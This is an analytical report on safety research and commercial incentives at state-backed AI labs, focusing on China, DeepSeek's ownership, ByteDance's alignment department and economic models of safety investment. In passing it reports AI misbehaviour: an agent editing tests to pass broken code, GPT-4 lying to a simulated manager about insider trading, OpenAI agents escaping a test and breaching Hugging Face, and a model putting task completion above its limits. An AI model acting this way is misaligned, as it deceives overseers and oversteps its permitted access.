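# Safety research and evaluation at state-backed AI labs

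## What a state-backed AI lab is and what counts as safety work

A state-backed AI lab is an organisation that trains AI models and is owned, directed or mainly funded by a government or a government-controlled body, or was founded by one. China has the most, and Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and several other countries also have them. These labs work on much the same technology as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, namely large models that write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. They differ from those companies in who funds them and who can ask for something in return.

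Safety research is the work of finding out whether a model could cause serious harm and preventing it from doing so. A company can recover part of the cost from customers who want a reliable product, but some of the work has no obvious buyer. A publicly funded lab might take on that work because it doesn't depend on sales, or neglect it because it has no customers to complain. To find out which happens, researchers first need to know which labs count as state-backed.

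### Four meanings of "state-backed"

People who call a lab state-backed may mean that the state owns it, pays for it, or decides what it works on, or that the lab can survive without revenue. A lab often meets some of these conditions but not others. A government can pay for a lab by giving it cash, lending it time on a public supercomputer, or buying its products. When it buys products, the government is a customer, and a lab that lives on government contracts still has to satisfy a buyer.

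A government-founded institute is the easiest kind of state-backed lab to recognise. The Beijing city government and China's Ministry of Science and Technology backed the creation of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the Shanghai city government supported the creation of Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2020. Both are non-profits funded mainly by public money. Officials have a say in their priorities, and neither institute depends on sales to operate. But Shanghai AI Laboratory has also worked with industry, building its first InternLM language model with SenseTime, a listed company that sells AI software.

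China Telecom's research institute, TeleAI, is a different case. The central government controls China Telecom, so by ownership TeleAI is about as state-backed as a lab can be. But China Telecom is also a publicly listed telephone and cloud company that sells services using TeleAI's models, so TeleAI indirectly has customers.

Another kind of state-backed lab is a university consortium that trains models on public computers. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal technical universities, released the language model Apertus in 2025 after training it at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The public owns the universities and the computer, but academics chose the research, and Apertus doesn't have to make money.

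The remaining form is a company with state shareholders. It is the hardest to classify, because a state's shareholding can mean anything from outright control to a passive investment.

Whether a lab does safety work that earns it nothing depends most on its need for revenue and probably least on who owns it. A state-owned company that publishes quarterly results may face more commercial pressure than a private lab with a rich patron.

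An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or tests AI risks but does not compete to build leading models. Britain's AI Security Institute is the standard example. It examines models built by others, so its spending shows what a government, rather than a developer, will pay for safety. The distinction between institute and developer is less clear in China. The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as the country's counterpart to such institutes, but it is a network of existing organisations that includes Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models.

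### DeepSeek as a test of the definition

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose V3 and R1 models made it famous in early 2025, is a good test of the definition. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit inside High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, and High-Flyer then funded it entirely. ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026), a newsletter analysis, describes the policy of those years as no fundraising, no listing and no commercialisation. In April 2026, just before outside money arrived, Liang had 84.29% of the economic interest and all of the votes, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*. The state had not founded DeepSeek and, at that point, owned none of it.

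Two funding rounds in 2026 brought the state in.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Talks from April, closing in June, registry change in July | Launch in July, closing in October, registry change on 17 November |
| Amount | About 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Valuation afterwards | About 351 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
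| Largest investors | Liang (20 billion), Tencent (10 billion), the battery maker CATL (5 billion) | Tencent and CATL (10 billion each) |
| State investors' part of the money | About 2% | About 27% |

Press reports give other totals, mostly because they refer to different rounds, stages of fundraising or currencies. A figure of 50 billion yuan may refer to the whole first round or to the original target of the second. DeepSeek raised that target to 80 billion and finished at about 100 billion, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The more exact figure of 105.5 billion came out a week later. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* (2026) dates the first round to April, when word of it began to circulate, while most outlets date it to June. The headline of AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies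 DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) uses Singapore dollars.

The first-round valuation is the least settled number. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, cites a source who put it at about 400 billion yuan. But the luggage maker Anhui Korrun told its stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of 350.88 billion. The national AI fund paid about 0.98 billion yuan for about 0.28% in the same round, which implies 350 billion. Because these two separate purchases agree so closely, they are better evidence than one unnamed source. DeepSeek had not commented on the second round's amounts by 19 November, as 刘 (2026) noted in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, so the figures for the stakes come from China's company registry, while those for the sums come mostly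 from leaks.

The only state investor in DeepSeek's first round was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a government-backed fund set up in early 2025. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that the fund had considered leading the round but then sharply scaled down its plans. Its 0.28% stake appears in registry data published in July in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). For the second round, 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays figures from the technology outlet The Information, lists the national fund with another 1 billion yuan, alongside China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment bank CICC, CITIC Securities and the insurer China Life, most of them with between 2 and 8 billion yuan each.

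The 27% in the table is the state investors' share of the money raised in that round, not of the company. Investors in the round paid 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, which bought them about 17% of DeepSeek, so the state investors bought roughly 4.6%. Adding the national fund's earlier purchase, which the new shares diluted, brings the total to a little under 5%. The fund's own part of this is about 0.4%, if it paid the same price as everyone else. The real state interest could be somewhat larger, since Chinese venture funds often raise part of their own capital from local governments, but nothing in the published figures puts it near a majority.

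Liang kept control of DeepSeek, though his stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4% after the second round, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The structure of the investment further protects his control. Most of the investors put their money into a limited partnership, in which one partner manages and the others supply capital, instead of buying shares in DeepSeek. The second-round partnership owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, and its managing partner is a firm in which Liang holds 99%. The other investors in the partnership have no votes, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). China Mobile, a state company many times DeepSeek's size, accepted those terms. Some other state investors refused to invest this way, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*.

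The national fund got better terms than the other investors. In the first round it bought its shares directly, with voting rights and without the five-year ban on selling that bound the others, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which relays a Reuters report that Reuters could not independently verify. ciw.news concludes that anyone doing business with DeepSeek is now dealing with Liang and Beijing. That seems to overstate the influence of a very small holding, which cannot outvote a founder with two thirds of the company. Still, small state stakes in China sometimes carry rights out of proportion to their size. In 2021 a state-controlled firm took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name a director. The ciw.news analysis refers to Beijing's "only outside seat" at DeepSeek, but the terms it lists are voting rights and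 freedom to sell, not a directorship.

Under this definition, DeepSeek is a private lab with state shareholders, not a state-backed lab. The state did not found it, has supplied about 19% of the money in its two funding rounds, owns about 5% of it and cannot outvote its founder. Beijing can also direct a Chinese company without owning shares. It has regulators and influences who gets scarce computing chips, and DeepSeek has already helped Huawei and other domestic chipmakers make their products better at running large models. But all of this is true to some degree of every large AI company in China, so a definition that counted it would make them all state-backed and leave nothing to compare. The Wire China noted reports that the Trump administration was discussing equity stakes in OpenAI and other American labs. By the same test, a small stake of that kind would not make OpenAI a state-backed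 lab.

Hedge fund money meant DeepSeek did not have to rely on customers, but that independence is shrinking just as state money comes in. According to Jiang's source, Liang told investors that the company was interested only in making its models more intelligent. But some of those investors have pressed for more ways to charge users, and Business Standard's *China's DeepSeek taps CITIC Securities for domestic IPO* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was preparing to list in Shanghai, partly to fund better incentives for staff whom rivals were hiring away. IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) reported that DeepSeek added commercial telecoms services to its registered line of business in late November. Its safety record is therefore useful mainly as a comparison for the state-backed labs.

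### What counts as safety work

Suppose someone asks a model for help breaking into a water company's control network. Several kinds of safety work are relevant to that request, and they differ more than the shared label suggests.

Content safety means preventing outputs that are illegal, offensive or politically forbidden. A content-safety tester writes a long list of requests the model should refuse, sends them all, and counts the refusals. The list might include requests involving the water company, fraud or pornography. In China, it would also include requests about many political subjects.

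An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, which includes the refusal count. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests more narrowly whether a model could enable serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the creation of a biological weapon. For the water company, testers would build a replica of the network, give the model hacking tools, and measure how often it gets in and how much help it needs. They would also try to train or prompt the model not to refuse, because a refusal doesn't show whether it could do the task. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because a determined user can train the refusals away. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model may be incapable or the testers may not have given it the right tools or enough attempts.

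Alignment is the work of making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. The worry here is that a model given a harmless job will break into a network that stands in its way, without being asked to, because that is the quickest way to finish. Researchers study how such behaviour arises in training, how to detect it and how to train it out. Alignment doesn't guarantee that the developers' and users' intentions are good. The same methods that train a model to refuse help with a weapon can train it to repeat an official line on Taiwan, so a list of papers on alignment techniques can include some whose purpose is political control.

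Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models, either because people misuse them or through loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily restore that oversight. Dangerous-capability evaluations and much alignment research address frontier risk, but most content-safety work does not. For example, testing whether a model refuses forbidden political questions does not show whether it could take down a power grid.

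### The word *anquan*

Chinese usually uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety, which is roughly protection from accidents and unintended harm, and security, which is protection from attackers. The word appears in the terms for food safety (*shipin anquan*), national security (*guojia anquan*), cybersecurity, data security and content safety. *Rengong zhineng anquan*, the usual phrase for "AI safety", can equally be translated as "AI security", and translations of the same document sometimes differ. Chinese authors who need the distinction often put the English word in brackets after the Chinese one.

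The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which makes safety investment hard to measure. A lab that reports spending 100 million yuan on AI *anquan* might have spent 60 million on filtering forbidden content, 30 million on protecting user data and servers from intruders, and 10 million on testing whether its models could help someone build a weapon. An English summary that calls the total "AI safety spending" would overstate spending on frontier risk tenfold, even though the translation is accurate. Staff numbers, project lists and counts of research papers have the same problem. Translating the word as "security" can cause the opposite error by making alignment work look like routine network defence.

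English terms are imprecise too. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and Western companies also classify content moderation as "safety". But a search of an English-language budget can at least separate "safety" from "security". In Chinese, a search for *anquan* returns far too many results, while a search for *duiqi* (对齐), the technical word for alignment, misses almost all dangerous-capability testing. Reading what each project does and sorting it by the harm it addresses is slower but more reliable.

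## Which safety work brings a commercial return and which does not

The commercial return on safety work is the revenue, customers, market access or avoided liability that a developer gains from it. Knowing which harm a project addresses does not show whether anyone would pay for it. A company would do the safety work with the highest return even if nobody there worried about AI risk, so a lab's funding source should matter most for work that brings almost no return.

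### Five channels of return

Safety work brings a commercial return most directly when it makes a product more usable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that it also made models much more helpful. A model trained this way responds to what the user meant instead of just continuing the text.

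Safety work also brings a return through business customers, who ask for things that ordinary users don't. A bank that lets a model read incoming email needs to know that an instruction hidden in one message can't make the model send account details to a stranger. A developer that can't show this may lose the contract, or the bank may not use the model for anything important.

Safety testing also brings an immediate commercial return to developers that want Chinese users, because they can't launch a product without it. A company must get onto a government list before it can offer an AI product to the Chinese public. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that the list had more than 6,000 approved companies. To qualify, a developer needs, among other things, a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it must update at least once a month. China Media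 Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that the questions must cover every language and type of output the service offers, and that they put the regime's political security first.

Lower liability is a less dependable source of commercial return. Preventing harm prevents lawsuits, but research into harm can make a lawsuit easier for the plaintiff to win. If a company builds a deceptive model to study deception, it then has documents showing that it knew about the danger. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a court might be more likely to find such a company negligent after an accident.

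The last channel is reputation, which brings in customers and helps with hiring. Safety work earns a return this way when it prevents public embarrassment. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat called itself Sydney and threatened some users, which gave Microsoft an obvious reason to fix it. Outsiders rarely hear about failures that researchers catch before release.

### Sorting the work

Companies don't usually report income from safety work separately, so the ratings below are rough judgements about a typical commercial developer.

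| Kind of work | Main source of return | Size of return |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Users prefer the product | High |
| Content filters | Permission to launch, fewer embarrassments | High where the law requires them |
| Defences against misuse | Business customers, reputation | Medium, and negative if the model refuses too much |
| Fixing reward hacking (a model scoring well by unintended means) | Agents that do the job properly | High for failures customers notice |
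| Interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers) | Hiring, monitoring tools, better understanding of models | Low to medium, and slow |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Compliance, reputation | Low unless a regulator or customer asks |
| Tests for deception | Trust in agents | Low, but rising |
| Research on systems that do not yet exist | Almost none | Close to zero |

The commercial return on preventing reward hacking can depend on what customers notice. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a program, and the agent edits the tests so that the broken program passes. The company will soon find out and complain, so the agent's developer has a strong commercial reason to train it not to do this. That incentive is much weaker if the agent cheats in a way that takes a year to discover, or that nobody discovers.

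Defences against misuse can also drive away a developer's customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a report based on Reuters. Safety filters can fail to distinguish an investigator's questions about how a break-in worked from questions about how to carry one out.

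The results of dangerous-capability evaluations don't help a company sell its model. If a company tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon and the score is low, it has confirmed what customers already assumed. If the score is high, it faces a delayed release or expensive new safeguards. Legal requirements, such as those in the EU's AI Act, give companies a reason to run the tests but also to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues warn that paying outside testers only partly solves this, because testers who want repeat business may be lenient too. They also see a commercial benefit in the testing itself, since testers often have to make a model better at a task to find out what it can do, and the developer can reuse what the testers learn.

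Deception is hard to classify because the word covers ordinary errors as well as strategic lying. Customers will pay for fewer made-up answers, but strategic lying is rarer. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, traded on inside information and then gave its simulated manager a false explanation. A real trading firm would care a great deal about that, but it can't demand a fix for behaviour it hasn't detected.

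Research on AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of safe behaviour, for example, is among the safety work least likely to bring a commercial return. Such a system might take decades to build, might never work, and might at first be less capable than its competitors. Much of the funding for this work is public. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI.

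### What the leading companies published

Delaney and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this pattern. They looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. They read the three companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of them. They found 80 papers and matched each to the closest of 11 kinds of research. Separately, they considered how much each kind would help a company through reputation, regulation and usefulness.

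Of the 80 papers, 69 were in four areas: 31 on better use of human feedback, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness (making models behave reliably on unusual or hostile inputs), and 9 on safety evaluations. Only one was on "model organisms", which are small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them. None were on risks from several AI systems interacting, or on control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned.

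The result mostly fits the commercial explanation, since the largest category is also the one that improves products fastest. Interpretability fits less well, because it made up nearly a quarter of the papers but had little immediate return. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than incentives do. They left companies' values out of their analysis because they could not tell how values would translate into research choices. The count therefore shows that most of the work was in areas where safety research is also commercially useful, but not that companies chose those areas for commercial reasons.

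Counting papers is also an imperfect way to measure effort, because a paper may represent two weeks' work or two years'. Companies have reasons to keep results private, especially those that would help competitors build better products or help attackers defeat defences. If they withhold such results, their research may lean even further towards profitable work than their published papers do.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to stay largely uninterested in model organisms, interactions between systems and provably safe designs. They thought interest in control would grow if outside researchers showed that it worked, and interest in power-seeking would grow if models became capable enough to seriously attempt it. Since then, AI agents have made misalignment a practical problem. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported OpenAI's disclosure that it had notified more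 than 100 outside organisations of unexpected behaviour by its agents (*国内首家，字节 Seed 设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门*). A company in that position faces worried customers, possible legal claims and questions from governments, so detecting misaligned behaviour now has a commercial return that was hard to see in 2024.

OpenAI's research has moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists monitors that use interpretability as a working safeguard, reading a model's internal activity to help interrupt forbidden behaviour as it happens. Other projects examine whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested, and whether their written reasoning is reliable enough for human overseers to use. OpenAI has also published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six initial reports, despite the legal risk of documenting its own models' faults. The list covers one company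 and mixes research with announcements, so it shows that OpenAI has taken up new topics but not how much it spends on them.

### When a better model gets a better safety score

A lab can improve its safety scores without doing any safety work. A larger model that knows more will do better on a test of spotting false statements, for example, and the lab can report the higher score as progress on honesty. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing", and their paper *Safetywashing* measures how many safety tests allow it.

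They began with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They calculated one capability score per model, using a statistical method that finds the combination of test results on which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, zero means no consistent relationship, and a negative number means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

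| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its refusals | −31.4% |
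| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology questions | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to capability. The ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety test with a correlation of about 80% with ability is in practice another ability test. The result sometimes depended on the formula used. One common measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had 20.1%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

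When a safety score correlates highly with capability, ordinary commercial development will probably improve it anyway. A company gets paid for the better model, and the safety gain comes at no extra cost. That gain may be real, but it isn't evidence that anyone invested in safety. Tests with strongly negative correlations are more informative, because a lab that improves its score on them while its models become more capable has probably done some deliberate safety work.

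Safety work can have a buyer even when its correlation with capability is low or negative. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability in Ren and colleagues' data, yet business customers want it, because an outsider who can talk a bank's assistant out of its rules can do costly damage. By contrast, models became more sycophantic as they became more capable, and fixing this could lose a company a little business because some users enjoy being agreed with. To judge whether safety work is uncommercial, researchers therefore have to check both that a more capable model wouldn't have produced the same result and that no customer or regulator was already asking for it.

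### What the market pays for in China

In October 2026 ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok, created an alignment and preparedness department inside Seed, its AI research unit. The Chinese news outlet The Paper described Seed as the first leading Chinese lab to set up a separate department for this. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed, and ByteDance moved its existing Responsible AI team and some of its chatbot staff into the department, according to 联合早报's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. The department will write rules for model behavior, build evaluations, train models to follow the rules and monitor the models for risks. It will cover agent safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

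Until then, Chinese model developers had mostly put alignment under company-wide compliance, as 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* notes. The job of compliance staff is to get a product approved and keep it out of trouble. ByteDance says it created the new department because it regards safety as a core capability that determines whether models can be deployed at scale. On this view, alignment is part of the product, because a company won't give an agent access to its email, files and payments if the agent might ignore instructions.

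ByteDance planned to begin by hiring 10 researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised long-term investment and resources in line with its research on frontier models, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, but gave no budget. Ten is few for a company of ByteDance's size, though the department also has the staff who transferred. Few customers would ask for the weapons work. ByteDance may do it because it expects regulation, fears the damage from a disaster, or thinks it is right. But if most of the effort goes into making agents reliable, the department will mainly be an investment in a better product.

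Other Chinese companies sell safety as a service. In the simplest version, a small industry of online vendors helps companies that want to launch a product with the government filing. RealAI, a Beijing company, sells more technical services. It builds guardrails (filters and checks around a model) and has trained an attack model that probes leading models for weaknesses. It addresses problems including made-up answers, bias, leaked data and malicious instructions, according to 北京青年报's *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026). All of these can harm a paying customer within days of a launch.

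Investors seem to believe in that market. RealAI raised several hundred million yuan in two rounds in 2026, some of it from a fund under China Merchants Group, a state-owned conglomerate. It plans to use the money to bring large models into key business operations (可, 2026, *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资*). The state is thus helping to finance this safety work too, but through a company that has to find customers.

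Fangcun AI, which sells safety assessments, works closer to frontier risk. It tested DeepSeek's 4.1 model and reported large improvements over earlier versions, but also found cases in which the model prioritized finishing its task over staying within its limits. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that demand for independent testers will grow as more developers enter the market. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and publishing a test of a famous model advertises his company. Agents that overstep their limits could lead to loss of control, but they are also an immediate nuisance to any business that uses them, so a company can hope to sell tests for this behavior. Evidence of similar demand for tests of whether a model could help build a weapon is much harder to find.

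### What a lab without customers loses

A lab with no customers earns no revenue from making its product more usable and has no business buyers asking for protection. Its researchers may still want their model to follow instructions, since one that doesn't is of little use even for experiments. But the lab has no customers to cancel a contract when an agent cheats or leaks data, so it has to find such faults itself or rely on volunteers to report them.

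Government purchasing can replace some of this pressure, because a ministry can demand the same protection against leaks and attacks as a bank can. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports on Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, for the first nine months of 2025. Of the company's revenue from models installed on clients' own machines, 13.6% came from telecommunications companies, an industry that is mostly state-owned, and another 29.4% came from other public-sector clients.

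A state-backed lab still needs permission to offer a chatbot to the public, but it needs little or no permission if it only publishes research. A lab that sells nothing probably also faces less liability, because it has fewer contracts to breach. State discipline plays a similar role to liability, since officials can cut a lab's budget or replace its director after a scandal. That gives the lab a reason to prevent scandals, but also a reason not to look for faults that could cause one.

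Of the commercial returns on safety work, reputation has the closest state equivalent, which is political approval. Approval can reward work that customers would never buy. In September 2024 China's internet regulator oversaw the release of a safety framework warning that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. An expanded version followed a year later. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". A lab that studies loss of control can now tell its funders that it is working on a national priority. But officials also choose which dangers to prioritize. In September 2026 China's state security minister warned that advanced American models threaten Chinese infrastructure. A lab seeking approval might find it easier to study the dangers of American models than those of its own.

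Research on systems that do not yet exist depends on someone willing to fund ideas before they are popular. In Western countries, charitable donors often do this. According to an essay in ChinaTalk, they spend an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety, while independent safety work in China has almost no money. The essay argues that a state-centred system leaves less room for strange or unpopular questions, since researchers need official interest before they can start.

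Public funding also encourages safetywashing. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among its causes, because researchers can describe ordinary capability work as safety research to attract funders. If a ministry judged a lab by its scores on TruthfulQA or ETHICS, the lab could satisfy the ministry by training a larger model.

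## Whether freedom from the market raises or lowers safety investment

A lab with no customers lacks most of the commercial reasons to do safety work, but it also lacks the commercial reasons to cut that work short, because it does not have to release a model before a competitor does or explain a missed sales target to shareholders. People expect state-backed labs to do more or less safety work than companies depending on which of these effects they notice. Economists have studied the same disagreement about prisons, schools and building work, and their models help identify the assumptions behind it.

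### Why a state-backed lab might do more

The public-good argument has four steps:

1. Safety is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it.
2. Companies provide too little of it, because they can't charge everyone who benefits.
3. A state can pay for it out of taxes.
4. State-backed labs will therefore do more safety work than commercial ones.

Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, told the 2024 World AI Conference that safety is a global public good and that investment should shift towards it, according to the *Profile* of the lab by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

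The claim that safety is a public good is only partly true. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they crashed often, so companies have a commercial reason to make them safe. The claim is much stronger for frontier risk, where most of the people a lab protects are not its customers. But Zhou calls the good "global", which means that states also have too little incentive to invest. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so on a simple head count about five sixths of the benefit of Chinese safety research would go abroad. A government that considers only its own citizens would therefore spend too little on safety, though it has more reason to spend than a company does.

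How much companies underinvest in safety depends on why they neglect it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) separates two reasons: labs compete for a commercial prize, and each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its research creates for everyone. In the paper's main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6%.

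Gan then removes one reason at a time. If the labs no longer competed for the prize but still ignored most of the danger to others, the chance of catastrophe would be about 12%. If they counted all the danger from their own research but still competed, it would be 33%. So in this scenario, competition adds more risk than ignoring the danger to others. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, competition explains less than half of the gap on average. He chose these inputs to illustrate a mechanism, and nobody has measured them.

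For a state-backed lab, the calculation supports the public-good argument only if the lab has left the contest. If a ministry wants to own the world's best model, its lab is still competing, but for a different prize. Even when one lab does drop out, the effect is limited. In Gan's main scenario, when one lab slows almost to a stop, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring.

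The effect of a state subsidy on safety may also depend on its size. Jensen and colleagues modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts them all. They then added a government subsidy that made computing power cheaper for one developer. Where extra performance made safety much harder to achieve, a small subsidy made everyone less safe because performance rose faster than safety work could keep up. A very large subsidy improved safety because rivals had no practical chance of catching up, so the subsidized developer could shift computing power from performance to safety. A state that gives a lab enough to compete but not enough to win comfortably may therefore get the worst result.

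The effect of a subsidy also depends on which developer receives it. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually helps, while subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes things worse. Much public support for AI roughly amounts to making computing power cheaper for every developer, which lowers safety whenever better performance makes safety sufficiently harder to achieve.

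A lab that doesn't serve customers can at least use the computing power they would have taken. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan describes a lab that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Giving the customers' share to safety research would increase its computing power tenfold. But Gan also cites one leading lab's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Dropping those customers would therefore free at most 27% of that spending, and capability researchers would want it as much as safety researchers would.

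The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a state-backed lab will do more safety work because the state can pay for it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offers a version of the optimistic view, that the great majority of academic and non-profit groups would use subsidised computing power for public goods. It also warns that governments have at times funded needlessly risky research in other fields because they oversaw it poorly.

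State backing alone can't explain why two Chinese labs with similar backing differ in their safety research. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter asking labs to pause training the most powerful models. He has also called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen. Yet his academy has not been a major producer of safety research, according to the newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, has one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China.

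### Why it might do less

The funder argument starts from the people who decide whether the lab gets its money next year:

1. A lab does what its funder rewards.
2. Government funders reward capability they can see, such as a high place in a public ranking of models.
3. Nobody outside the lab is in a position to demand safety from it.
4. State-backed labs will therefore do less safety work than commercial ones.

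Researchers have motives of their own, which weakens the claim that a lab simply follows its funder. Many took the job because a problem interested them, and a director can protect work that no official asked for. Zhou seems to have done something like this in Shanghai. But Huang's case suggests that a director's opinions don't determine what a lab does either, and public statements are easy to make. According to the newsletter essay, it is plausible that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety partly to join a worldwide class of far-sighted technologists.

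Whether governments reward visible capability is an empirical question, and the answer can vary by ministry and year. A minister who has heard the country's leader speak about keeping AI under human control may want to see evidence of it. Private investors also like high rankings, so a preference for visible results doesn't by itself put state-backed labs behind companies on safety. The difficulty of showing off safety work could do so, since an official can be photographed with a new supercomputer but not with a disaster that was prevented.

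Outsiders can still put some pressure on a lab that has no customers. Independent researchers can test an open-weight model and publish the results, foreign partners can refuse to collaborate, and regulators can set rules, although governments often regulate their own bodies weakly. Customers also matter less than the funder argument implies, since they rarely ask for dangerous-capability tests. If almost no commercial lab does a certain kind of safety work, a state-backed lab cannot do much less of it.

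### Ownership and the incentive to cut corners

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to do so. Their main example was prisons. A contract can specify how many meals prisoners get, but it can't describe every situation in which a guard may use force. Their model concerns the aspects of quality that a contract can't specify.

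A manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), as when a prison hires cheaper guards and violence rises. Improving quality is worth β(i) after its costs. A mark after a letter, as in c′(e), means the extra gain or loss from a little more effort. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, so the manager stops when the personal reward for one more unit has fallen to 1.

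| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private ownership | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public ownership | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

A private owner keeps the savings from cost-cutting but doesn't bear the harm, so b′(e) is missing from the private condition and the owner cuts too much. To get paid for a quality improvement, the owner has to negotiate with the government, and they split the gain equally, which explains the ½.

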